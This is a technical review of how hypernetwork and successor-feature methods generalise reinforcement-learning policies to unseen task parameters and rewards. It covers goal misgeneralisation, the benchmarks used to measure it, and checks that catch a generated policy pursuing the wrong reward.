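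They tested the method on a set of tasks called the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which has two groups. In "overlapping" tasks, a single policy that ignores the context can do fairly well everywhere. Walking under different levels of gravity is one example. In "non-overlapping" tasks, such a policy is bound to do badly in at least one context. Most of these tasks multiply every action by c, which is either 1 or −1, or swap two control channels. Another asks the agent to keep a number x near zero when x changes at the rate

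c₁a + c₂a²

For small pushes, the right direction depends on the sign of c₁.

For each task, the researchers drew three separate sets of 20 contexts, one for training, one for testing inside the trained range and one for testing outside it. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the pole's length was between 0.3 and 0.85 in the first two sets, and between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.85 and 2 in the third. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and rescaled the returns to a range of about 0 to 1 for each task.

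They compared DMA\*-SH with several other methods:

- Domain randomisation trains one policy on all 20 contexts without any information about them.
- The conditioned policy receives the true context as an input.
- The Decision Adapter also receives the true context, and uses separate hypernetworks for the policy and the value function.
- DMA\* infers z in the same way as DMA\*-SH but gives it to the policy as an ordinary input, without a hypernetwork.

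| Method | Training contexts | Inside the range | Outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Conditioned policy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Decision Adapter | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| DMA\* | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DMA\*-SH | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The paper's headline gains come from the last column, which covers tests outside the range. There, DMA\*-SH beat domain randomisation by 58.1%, the conditioned policy by 11.5% and the Decision Adapter by 4.6%. The gains inside the range were smaller, at about 50%, 6% and 2%. Averaged over all three sets, the gains were 51.9%, 8.2% and 3.9%.

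Every method in the table did at least as well on unseen values inside the training range as on its training contexts. Outside that range, each lost between 19% and 23% of its training score. DMA\*-SH lost the least, but only by a small margin, so most of its lead outside the range was already present in training.

DMA\* is the most useful comparison for judging what the hypernetwork adds, because it infers the context in the same way as DMA\*-SH. DMA\*-SH scores 0.04 higher in every column. The two also differ in how much of the encoder's input the researchers randomly blanked out during training, since they used the proportion that worked best for each. The benefit of generating weights on this benchmark is therefore probably around 5%. That is still respectable, since DMA\*-SH also beat two methods that were told the context.

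Almost all of the gain over domain randomisation came from non-overlapping tasks. Outside the range, DMA\*-SH scored 0.73 on these tasks and domain randomisation scored 0.37. On overlapping tasks the scores were 0.59 and 0.55, so a policy given no information about its context did nearly as well.

Families of rewards resemble the non-overlapping tasks in that one policy may not suit every case. For example, no single policy can run at speeds of both 2 and 8. But those tasks' tests outside the trained range are easier than an unseen reward would be. In the tasks with reversed controls, c is 1 or −1 in all three sets, so the agent has always trained with both normal and reversed controls. Only the other quantity, such as the length of the pole, leaves the trained range. In the task with c₁ and c₂, both coefficients leave it, but the agent should push in the same direction at c₁ = 8 as at c₁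 = 5. A generator that reused its policy for the nearest trained context would often do well in these tests, but with desired speeds that policy would be for the wrong reward.

The researchers also measured how much information z contained about the true context. DMA\*-SH's z contained less than the z of the simpler versions, although its returns were higher. They suggest that z records whether the controls are normal or reversed and leaves out details that matter less for choosing actions, such as the exact mass. Losing small differences in mass may do no harm, but a generator that lost the difference between desired speeds of 8 and 9 would no longer follow the request.

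All these tasks kept the reward fixed, and the researchers say the method may be less effective when the context changes the reward. This is probably because the hypernetwork is trained with a prediction loss. A desired speed doesn't change the physics, so nothing in that training would make ω depend on it. The policy could receive ψ as an ordinary input, but it would then be a conditioned policy with respect to the reward. The researchers suggest adding a second hypernetwork as a possible extension.

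### When a hypernetwork can learn the parts of a task

Combinations raise a different difficulty because there are so many of them. Even eight reward terms, used up to three at a time, give 92 combinations. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) asked when a hypernetwork trained on some combinations will also handle the rest.

They began with an artificial problem in which they knew the right answer. A "teacher" hypernetwork contains M modules, Θ₁ to Θ_M, each of which is a full set of first-layer weights for a small network. A task is a list of M numbers, most of them zero, that says how much of each module to use:

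W(z) = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

The small network then computes its output from an input x as

y = a·ReLU(W(z)x)

where a is the same for every task. Hyper-MORL builds its policies in a similar way, with ten directions in place of the modules.

A "student" hypernetwork of the same form is trained on inputs and outputs from each task, without access to z or the teacher's modules. For each task, it fits its own list of numbers, ẑ, to the examples, and training then improves its modules. On a new task, its modules stay fixed and it fits only ẑ.

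This isn't quite zero-shot transfer, because the student fits ẑ to examples of the new task by gradient descent. HyperZero has to produce a policy from ψ alone, which is harder. But fitting ẑ can't correct poorly learned modules, so the test still shows whether the student has learned modules it can reuse.

Schug and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the student makes no errors on any task exactly when its modules are a mixture of the teacher's. The student must have as many modules and hidden units as the teacher and no more modules than inputs, the inputs must cover the whole input space, and the teacher's weights must not be degenerate. The condition is

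a_σ(i) Θ_σ(i) = ε_i â_i Θ̂_i F for every hidden unit i

In this formula, Θ_i stands for the weights that all the modules give to hidden unit i, and hats mark the student's weights. The student's hidden units may be in a different order (σ) and have flipped signs (ε_i = ±1). F is an invertible matrix that mixes the modules, so the modules are identified "up to linear transformation".

For example, suppose the teacher has modules Θ₁ and Θ₂, and the student has learned Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂. The student can recover Θ₁ by adding half of each, and it can build any other combination too. It therefore performs perfectly on every task, though neither of its modules matches one of the teacher's. Likewise, a hypernetwork for reward weights doesn't need separate modules for speed and energy.

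Solving the training tasks perfectly is enough to reach such a solution only if every module appears in at least one task and the modules are connected, meaning that no group of them appears only in isolation from the rest. The student also can't be much larger than the teacher, since a student with more modules than training tasks could give each task its own module and learn nothing about what the tasks share. If these conditions hold, the number of training combinations needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

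Connection matters because without it the student can learn the modules' hidden units in inconsistent orders. Suppose module A gives its two hidden units the weights p and q, and module B gives them r and s. Together, the modules produce the weights p + r and q + s. If no training task links A and B, the student might learn B with its units in the opposite order, s and r. Each module still works perfectly alone, but together they now produce p + s and q + r, which generally gives a different function.

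Schug and colleagues then made the teacher deeper and gave the students a limited number of examples. They compared two hypernetworks, one linear and one nonlinear, with MAML and with ANIL, which shares all layers except the last between tasks. All four had similar numbers of parameters. The table shows how often each student's largest output matched the teacher's when there were eight modules.

| Design | One module at a time: trained | One module at a time: new | Up to two modules: trained | Up to two modules: new |
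| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 96% | 27% | 97% | 96% |
| Linear hypernetwork | 88% | 27% | 90% | 87% |
| ANIL | 66% | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| MAML | 65% | 47% | 61% | 61% |

When training tasks combined up to two modules, the nonlinear hypernetwork did almost as well on new combinations as on trained ones. When they used only one module at a time, its accuracy fell from 96% to 27%, well below ANIL's, and its training accuracy gave no sign of this problem. The paper's count of possible tasks implies that the teacher chooses modules separately for each layer, so these new tasks pair familiar choices from different layers. Every module had appeared in training, but the training tasks didn't connect them.

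When one module was left out of training altogether, both hypernetworks similarly did worse than ANIL and MAML on tasks that needed it.

The hypernetworks also overfit to the number of modules combined in training tasks. After training on tasks that combined at most two, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 78% on new tasks that combined four and 33% on those that combined all eight. The linear one scored 83% and 61%. Taking more gradient steps to fit ẑ seemed to help but didn't solve the problem. A similar test of MORLAX's humanoid would weight all six objectives after training on rewards that used no more than two.

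The evidence on student size is less clear. Students needed slightly more capacity than the teacher to train well. In the original artificial problem, much larger students learned poorer modules when each module was either fully present in a task or absent, but extra size did no harm when the amount of each module varied continuously. Schug and colleagues caution that their theory assumes unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right modules.

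### Recombined preferences and goals

The next experiment changed the reward. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid with walls and four objects, each in one of eight colours. When it steps onto an object, the object disappears and the agent receives the value of that colour. There are eight preference modules, p₁ to p₈, each of which lists a value for every colour, and a task adds up to three of them:

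w = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + … + z₈p₈

Here w is the list of values that defines the specified reward.

In an invented example, one module assigns red a value of 1 and blue a value of −1, and another assigns red 0 and blue 2. Averaging the two gives 0.5 for both colours. An agent with the first preferences collects red and avoids blue, and one with the second collects only blue. An agent with the averaged preferences should take whichever object is easier to reach, which neither of the original policies does.

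The researchers calculated the optimal action values for each task and recorded them along the path of an agent that followed those values. A model then used recordings from 16 arrangements of the objects to fit ẑ, and predicted the action values in 16 new arrangements. The model did not receive w, so it had to infer the agent's preferences from the recordings.

On new combinations of preferences, both hypernetworks predicted the action values more accurately than ANIL and MAML. Predicting these values takes more than adding up what the hypernetworks had learned about each module, because optimal values don't add up the way rewards do.

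The hypernetworks did worse when the training tasks broke either condition. Their error rose significantly when one preference module never appeared in training. It also rose when the researchers divided the eight modules into two groups of four and combined modules only within each group. The number of training tasks is unlikely to explain this second result, since the divided version had 20 kinds of training task and the connected version had 24. Both versions were tested on the same ten pairs of modules, which neither had trained on.

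A team could create the same gap by accident when choosing reward weights. Suppose it trains a humanoid on mixtures of speed and energy saving, and separately on mixtures of arm swing and smoothness. H may handle all of these mixtures well and still fail when a user asks for speed and arm swing together. Unlike the descriptors in the toy problem, which always varied together, these two groups of rewards never appear together, so nothing in training makes H learn them in a compatible form.

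In a second experiment, tasks were defined by goals, and the hypernetwork learned a policy instead of action values. Each goal had four parts: the maze, the object to reach, the action to perform on it, and the quarter of the grid where it lay. On new combinations of these parts, the hypernetworks chose the optimal action more often than ANIL and MAML. When one quarter of the grid never appeared as a goal in training, the hypernetworks' accuracy fell more than that of ANIL or MAML. Schug and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypernetworks' advantage comes from reusing the parts of a goal.

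These are the most relevant results so far on unseen rewards, but they come from three runs of each design on small grids. In the preference experiment, the amount of each module in use was always between 0.5 and 1 in both training and testing, so the tests included new combinations of modules but no strengths outside the training range. ANIL and MAML also adapt ordinary weights to each task rather than using a conditioned policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether generating weights is better than feeding ẑ to one network as an input.

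### A label that helps only in training

Adding an accurate description of the task can also make generalisation worse. Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, found this with ARC-1D puzzles, which come from outside reinforcement learning. Each puzzle shows three rows of coloured cells before and after the same change, such as flipping a block of cells, and the solver has to apply that change to a fourth row.

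The hypernetwork reads the three example pairs and outputs all of the roughly 1,400 weights of a tiny Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The Transformer then changes the fourth row without receiving the examples. The hypernetwork itself has about 10,000 weights. One version received only the examples, and another also received a code identifying which of 14 transformations was in use.

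Fehr and Torr tested both on ten compositions, each of which applies two trained transformations in a row. They also left out each of the 14 transformations in turn, trained on the other 13, and tested on the missing one. "Solved" means every cell was right. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Test | Identifier given? | Trained tasks solved | New tasks: cells correct | New tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
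| Compositions | Yes | 93.0% | 67.7% | 0.05% |
| Compositions | No | 57.4% | 75.5% | 1.00% |
| Unseen transformations | Yes | 97.0% | 68.5% | 0.29% |
| Unseen transformations | No | 64.7% | 81.9% | 9.14% |

The identifier raised the share of trained tasks solved by more than 30 percentage points but lowered every score on new tasks. A likely reason is that the hypernetwork needed the examples less, since the identifier alone was enough to tell which transformation to apply in training. It could therefore learn a separate set of weights for each identifier, which would be little use on a new task.

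The generated weights fit this explanation. A linear classifier could identify the transformation from the weights alone every time when they were generated with the identifier, but only 60.9% of the time when they were generated without it. Most of the overlap without the identifier was between related transformations, such as different versions of moving a block. Some overlap may be useful if it allows what was learned from similar transformations to be reused for a new one.

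The scale is very small, and even the better version failed on 99% of compositions and 91% of unseen transformations. The share of correct cells overstates performance, since copying the input row would probably get many cells right. The hypernetwork trained on about 561,000 puzzles, made by recolouring and shifting a few hundred originals, so it didn't learn to generate weights from only a few examples.

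A policy generator could learn to rely on a label in the same way if ψ included a task number or identified each goal by its position in a list.

### Scores that don't identify the goal

These experiments measured returns, prediction errors or agreement with the right answer, and none identified which reward the policies were optimizing when they failed.

Each task in the DMA\*-SH tests had only one reward, so a failing policy couldn't have been pursuing another reward from the family. It could still look as if it had the wrong goal. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent pushes a point-like mass towards a target. If it wrongly infers that its controls are normal when they are reversed, it may drive the mass steadily away from the target. One could test for this by restoring the normal controls while keeping the generated weights fixed. If the mass then went to the target, the agent had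 the right goal but was wrong about its controls.

The ARC-1D puzzles require fewer steps, because a wrong answer can be compared with the answers that the trained transformations would give. If the examples show mirroring followed by filling in a shape, and the generated network only does the mirroring, it has competently done a familiar task. If its answer matches none of the trained transformations, it has probably just failed.

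In the experiment with recombined goals, an agent might be told to reach the purple object in the one quarter of the grid that training left out. It might instead go straight to an object in a familiar quarter, which would be goal misgeneralisation, or wander, which would be a capability failure. Both behaviours could match the optimal policy's actions equally often, but recording where each episode ended and what the agent did there would distinguish them.

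The preference experiment would allow the most direct test, because the hypernetwork generates a network that predicts values. When only one object is left on the grid and the agent is next to it, the predicted value of stepping onto it should equal the value of its colour. Repeating this for all eight colours would give the preferences that the generated network acts on. The researchers could compare these with the requested w and with every mixture used in training. If they were closer to a trained mixture than to w, the hypernetwork would have produced values for a different reward from the one requested.

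## Ways to keep generated policies faithful to the specified reward

The measures that take the fewest resources come before training, when the developer chooses the generator's training tasks. Later measures change the training objective or test each policy before use. None of these measures addresses all four causes of failure.

### Choosing the training parameters

If two descriptors always vary together, H may respond to the wrong one, so the training tasks need to include cases where they vary separately. In the toy problem, the rewarded side always matched an irrelevant room label, and one more task is enough to separate them. If that task rewards the right-hand target in a room labelled −1, the expert's action of +1 requires u₁ − u₂ = 1. The original tasks require u₁ + u₂ = 1, so u₁ must be 1 and u₂ must be 0.

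DCoPilot breaks up such pairs by training on every combination of its chosen server counts and temperature settings. With five values per parameter, this approach needs 25 experts for two parameters and 15,625 for six. The results of Schug and colleagues suggest that a well-connected subset of the combinations can be enough. Training on every combination also doesn't help with features that never appear in the task parameter.

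A generator can switch behavior in the wrong place unless its training parameters include some close to the true switching point. That point isn't known beforehand, but comparing experts trained at different parameters shows roughly where it is. In the toy problem, the expert goes left at w = 0.1 and right at w = 0.6. Training further experts at 0.35, 0.475 and 0.5375, each halfway between the nearest experts that disagree, narrows the interval containing the switch to a width of 0.0625. A generator that fits all five experts and switches only once sends at most 7.5% of requests to the wrong target, down from 30%. With six reward weights, the boundary is a surface instead of a point, and locating it takes many more experts.

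*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and Jayawardana, 2024) automates the choice of training tasks. The method estimates training performance on each candidate task, assumes that performance on other tasks falls in proportion to their distance from it, and uses Bayesian optimisation to pick the next one. For target speeds and the reward −|v − ψ|, the assumption is exactly right, since a cheetah that holds a speed of 5 loses |5 − ψ| per step. The method is less useful near points where the best policy switches. In the toy problem, going left at w = 0.55 loses only 0.1 in reward, so a method that targets large losses is unlikely to train there.

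How often each task appears in training also matters. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which is mainly about training language-model agents, analyses a problem with two actions and two contexts. The actions give rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 in the first context, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. If the first context makes up 90% of training, a policy that ignores the context and always takes the first action gets an average reward of 0.58, when the maximum possible is 0.6. The paper proves that a standard learning algorithm finds the policy that responds to the context if the mix of contexts is balanced enough, while an unbalanced mix leads to a bias towards one action.

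Finally, training should include the ends of the range. If users may request a speed of 12, training an expert at 12 lets the hypernetwork interpolate rather than extrapolate, provided that the expert reaches 12. Li and colleagues tested candidate reward functions at the extremes and report that leaving out the feedback from these tests increased temperature violations 5- to 70-fold, although their table shows a rise of about 140-fold in one group of tasks. Adding training parameters was practical for DCoPilot. Going from 8 combinations to 32 raised the total time from 37 to 96 minutes, mostly because the researchers recorded the experts one after another.

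### Training on the specified reward

Because the reward formula works for any ψ, a team could first distil a generator, then draw new values of ψ, run the generated policies and adjust H using the specified reward. In the toy problem at w = 0.45, an agent that occasionally goes left gets more reward by doing so, and reinforcement learning would then move the switch towards 0.5. This effect weakens as the switch approaches 0.5, because the difference between the two rewards shrinks to zero.

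*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) reuses each recorded step by estimating what would have happened under a slightly different task parameter. It assumes that the physics and the reward both change linearly with the parameter near the trained value. This estimate helps with physics, which is hard to recompute, but is unnecessary for a reward with a known formula. Suppose a cheetah with a target speed of 5 runs at 5.5, for a reward of −0.5. The linear estimate of its reward for a target of 6 is +0.5, which is better than a perfect run, while the exact formula gives −0.5.

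Training on the specified reward can't correct a policy that relies on a regularity shared by every training task. If the coin is always beside the wall, a policy that runs to the wall earns full reward for every value of the reward parameters ψ, even if it ignores the coin.

### Varying what could stand in for the goal

The environment has to vary as well, so that the substitute goal and the real one sometimes lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how often the two must differ. If the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the wall still earns at least 99% of the maximum return. Training that stops within 1% of the best return can therefore still produce this agent. They prove a general version of this result for any training that maximises average return.

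Their alternative is to minimise the worst regret instead of the average. An adversary searches for the levels with the highest regret, where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible, and training concentrates on those. An agent that ignores the coin has its highest regret where the coin is away from the wall, so the adversary finds these levels even if nobody anticipated that the agent might learn to seek the wall. The researchers prove that a policy close to the optimum of this objective can't misgeneralise its goal within the set of available levels.

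In practice the adversary is imperfect. Policies trained on random levels learned the wrong goal in two of the three maze games until about 10% of levels separated the two goals, and in the third until about 1% did. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method still learned the right goal at 1%. The most flexible adversary, when given the true maximum return for each level, succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but that maximum is not available for most robots. The method also needs a simulator that can produce levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

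The same idea could apply to task parameters, though the paper doesn't test this. With the toy generator that switches at 0.35, regret peaks at 0.3 just above the switch, so an adversary would train there first and the switch would move up. Once the switch reaches 0.49, the highest regret is 0.02.

### Several candidate rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair an agent that had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their algorithm, ACE, explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and saved images from the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. It compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right one. The agent then trained on the chosen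 reward for another 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

ACE's gain over the simple program is more than four times the ordinary agent's, and ACE went back for coins that the ordinary agent ran past. But it missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper doesn't separate failures caused by pursuing the wrong goal from deaths along the way. The paper claims to use no new reward information in the new environment, but a person's choice between two rewards is new reward information, so 65.42% is the fairer figure for that claim. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

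ACE needs images from the new environment and further training there, so it does not transfer directly to a generator that must work without more training. A team could still adapt its central idea by training several hypernetworks that all fit the training tasks but differ as much as possible elsewhere, and asking the user whenever their policies disagree. In the toy problem, a generator that follows the rewarded side and one that follows the room label agree on both training tasks. Given (1, −3), one goes right and the other left, which exposes the ambiguity before any harm is done. For target speeds and reward weights, the specified reward is already known, so the team can settle the disagreement in a simulator without asking anyone. Asking makes more sense for goal images, where no formula defines success.

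### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the maze game with cheese near the top-right corner. After two-thirds of training, they showed GPT-4 some of the agent's runs and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable as goals. The agent then ran 158 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and they trained a reward model on its choices. For the last third of training, the agent returned to the original mazes, and the reward model replaced the game's reward.

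The researchers varied the size of the area that could contain the cheese from 1 to 10. The new agent earned more in the test mazes at sizes 2 to 7 and 9, but not at size 1. The cheese never moved in training at size 1, so the original mazes gave the agent no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner, whatever the reward model had learned. GPT-4 was also only 77% accurate at judging whether a run reached the cheese, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. It was still much better at judging runs than at solving mazes itself, which it did 10% of the time.

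Nait El Barj and Sautory acknowledge that training directly in the mazes GPT-4 suggested would have been simpler, but they assumed that the true reward wasn't available there. It is available to a generator that has a reward formula, so the reward model adds little. Their first step, showing a language model the training tasks and asking what never varies, is still useful and takes little effort. The model's suggestions still need to be sorted, since moving the goal was one of eight in the example they give.

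### Checks before deployment

The easiest check is to refuse any ψ outside the trained range, and DCoPilot's design already assumes this limit. The check prevents the robot from silently running at 4 when someone asks for 12. It misses wrong switches inside the range, and testing each number separately also misses new combinations, such as low friction with low gravity when training varied them one at a time. Measuring the distance to the nearest training task is stricter, but it rejects some requests that the generator would handle well.

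Running the policy in simulation under the specified reward is far more informative, but it is hard to know what score to expect because an unseen ψ has no expert. One way to get a comparison is to generate policies for many other parameters and score them all under the requested reward. At w = 0.45 in the toy problem, the policy generated for that request scores 0.45, while the one generated for w = 0.1 scores 0.55, so the second policy is the better one to run. One 1,000-step episode for each of 40 candidates takes 40,000 steps, or 4% of what HyperZero needed to train a single expert. However, this comparison won't reveal a fault that every generated policy shares, and the fault will appear only if the simulator separates the coin from the wall. A policy can also pass in simulation and fail on a real machine. Li and colleagues suggest adding safety layers that act while the controller is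 running, but leave them to future work.

A generator such as HyperZero outputs a value function with each policy, which allows one more check. If the value function predicts a discounted return of 80 but the run's discounted return under the specified reward is 50, something is wrong. This check needs no expert and can continue during real use. It works best when the policy fails in a way that the predicted return doesn't account for.

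Comparing the value function's prediction with the reward the agent earns is a weaker check when one hypernetwork generates both the policy and the value function from a shared summary of the task. Suppose that in the toy problem, where going right earns w and going left earns 1 − w, the summary contains a single "right" signal that turns on at w = 0.35. When the signal is on, the policy goes right and the value function predicts w. When it is off, the policy goes left and the value function predicts 1 − w. Both are perfect on the training tasks. At w = 0.45, the agent goes to the wrong target, but the check passes because the predicted and earned rewards are both 0.45. A separate value network that switched at w = 0.55 would have predicted 0.55, and the mismatch would have revealed the error.

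MORLAX trains two hypernetworks, which are less likely to make identical mistakes but can still do so because both learn from the same tasks. Agreement between predicted and actual returns shows that the system can predict its own behaviour, but it doesn't show that the generated policy pursues the specified reward.

### Computing behaviour from the reward

With all these measures, the link between ψ and the policy is learned and then inspected. Other methods build part of the link into their design. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the main versions.

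Successor features start from a list of features φ that describe each step, such as speed and energy use. (In this part φ means features, not the value-function weights that HyperZero generates.) The reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ·w

For each policy π, the agent learns D_π(s, a), the discounted total of every feature that it can expect after taking action a in state s. The value of the action is then

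Q_π(s, a) = D_π(s, a)·w

D_π doesn't depend on the reward, so evaluating an old policy under a new reward takes one multiplication. With several stored policies, the agent can pick whichever action has the highest value under any of them. If the D_π are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as the best stored policy. Universal successor features replace the stored policies with one network that takes w as an input, which is faster to use but has to generalise across values of w.

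Most rewards r aren't exactly a weighted sum φ·w of the chosen features φ. For these rewards, the method finds the weights w that minimise the average squared difference between r and φ·w, then optimises φ·w instead of r. Anyone can therefore inspect the objective being optimised, even when it doesn't match r well.

Suppose a robot has just two features, one for touching something red and one for touching something blue. The user wants red balls, has no use for red cups, and mildly likes anything blue. If all four kinds of object are equally common in the data, the best fit is w = (0.5, 0.2):

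| Object | Specified reward | Fitted reward φ·w | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red ball | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cup | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue ball | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blue cup | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The robot will wrongly prefer a red cup to a blue ball. But the table shows this before the robot moves, so the user can add a feature for shape or cancel the request. A user can't check the thousands of weights in a generated policy this way. The fit also depends on the data. If red cups were four times as common as red balls, the weight on red would be 0.2 and the robot would be indifferent among all four objects.

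Forward-backward representations learn the features instead of relying on a designer. They model how often a policy will visit each future state s⁺, with later visits discounted, as a product of two learned lists of numbers, F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺), measured relative to how common s⁺ is in the data. For a new reward, the agent computes

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

and chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), training makes F·z the value function for the reward

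R_z(s) = B(s)·E[BBᵀ]⁻¹z

Substituting the formula for z gives the least-squares fit of the reward r to the features B, so we can read the objective here too. For the same reason, *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding the task code as linear regression.

Reading the objective doesn't guarantee that the policy pursues it. For universal successor features, Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss in value by

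C₁‖r − φ·w‖ + C₂‖D − D̂‖

where D̂ is the learned version of D and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first part is the remainder, which a user can estimate in advance. The second is the error in predicting future features, and it can be large for values of w that training covered poorly. A policy could then serve the wrong reward even though the fitted one is perfect, so the behavioural tests are still necessary. Forward-backward representations can in theory handle any reward, but a finite number of features leaves errors that are closely related to the remainder. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that learning them from a fixed set of recordings can produce errors outside the recorded data. In a small grid experiment, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods had similar total errors and mostly differed in where the errors came from.

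### Function encoders

Ingebrand and colleagues apply the idea of a fitted reward to the task description alone. Their function encoder learns a set of basis functions g₁, g₂, … (100 in their experiments) and writes each reward as

r ≈ c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + …

Each coefficient is an average of r times the matching basis function over sampled data, so computing the code c takes milliseconds. The code is linear in r, so if a new reward is the average of two training rewards, its code is the average of their codes. An encoder that is accurate for the training rewards is therefore also accurate for any weighted sum of them.

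In a version of Ms. Pac-Man, the agent had to infer a goal location from 10,000 samples of the reward. It succeeded 20% more often with a function encoder than with existing multi-task methods. A transformer that read the samples directly also performed well but took four times as long to train. Performance fell when the researchers weakened the encoder so that its code no longer reproduced the reward accurately. In a game of tag against ten opponents, the agent with the function encoder finished on average half as far from its target as it did with the next-best method, while an agent that received only the opponent's number did poorly. For predicting how cheetahs with different bodies move, the best version of the function encoder had a 37.5% lower squared error than a transformer.

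None of these results shows transfer to an unseen reward, because training for Ms. Pac-Man included every reward function in the test. The policy is also an ordinary conditioned one that takes the code c as an extra input. A user can reconstruct the reward from c to check which reward the policy received, but the policy may still respond to c incorrectly. A hypernetwork that received c in place of ψ could fail in the same way. Ingebrand and colleagues suggest using a value function Q(s, a, c)·c, which would bring the method close to universal successor features.

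All of these methods depend on features that span the rewards users will ask for. Di Ventura and colleagues note that successor features usually learn φ with a separate objective, which determines what information φ keeps before the reward is known. In the cheetah experiment, the function encoder's accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than ten basis functions. Adding more takes little compute, but even a hundred functions fitted to rewards for speed may be unable to express a reward for keeping quiet.
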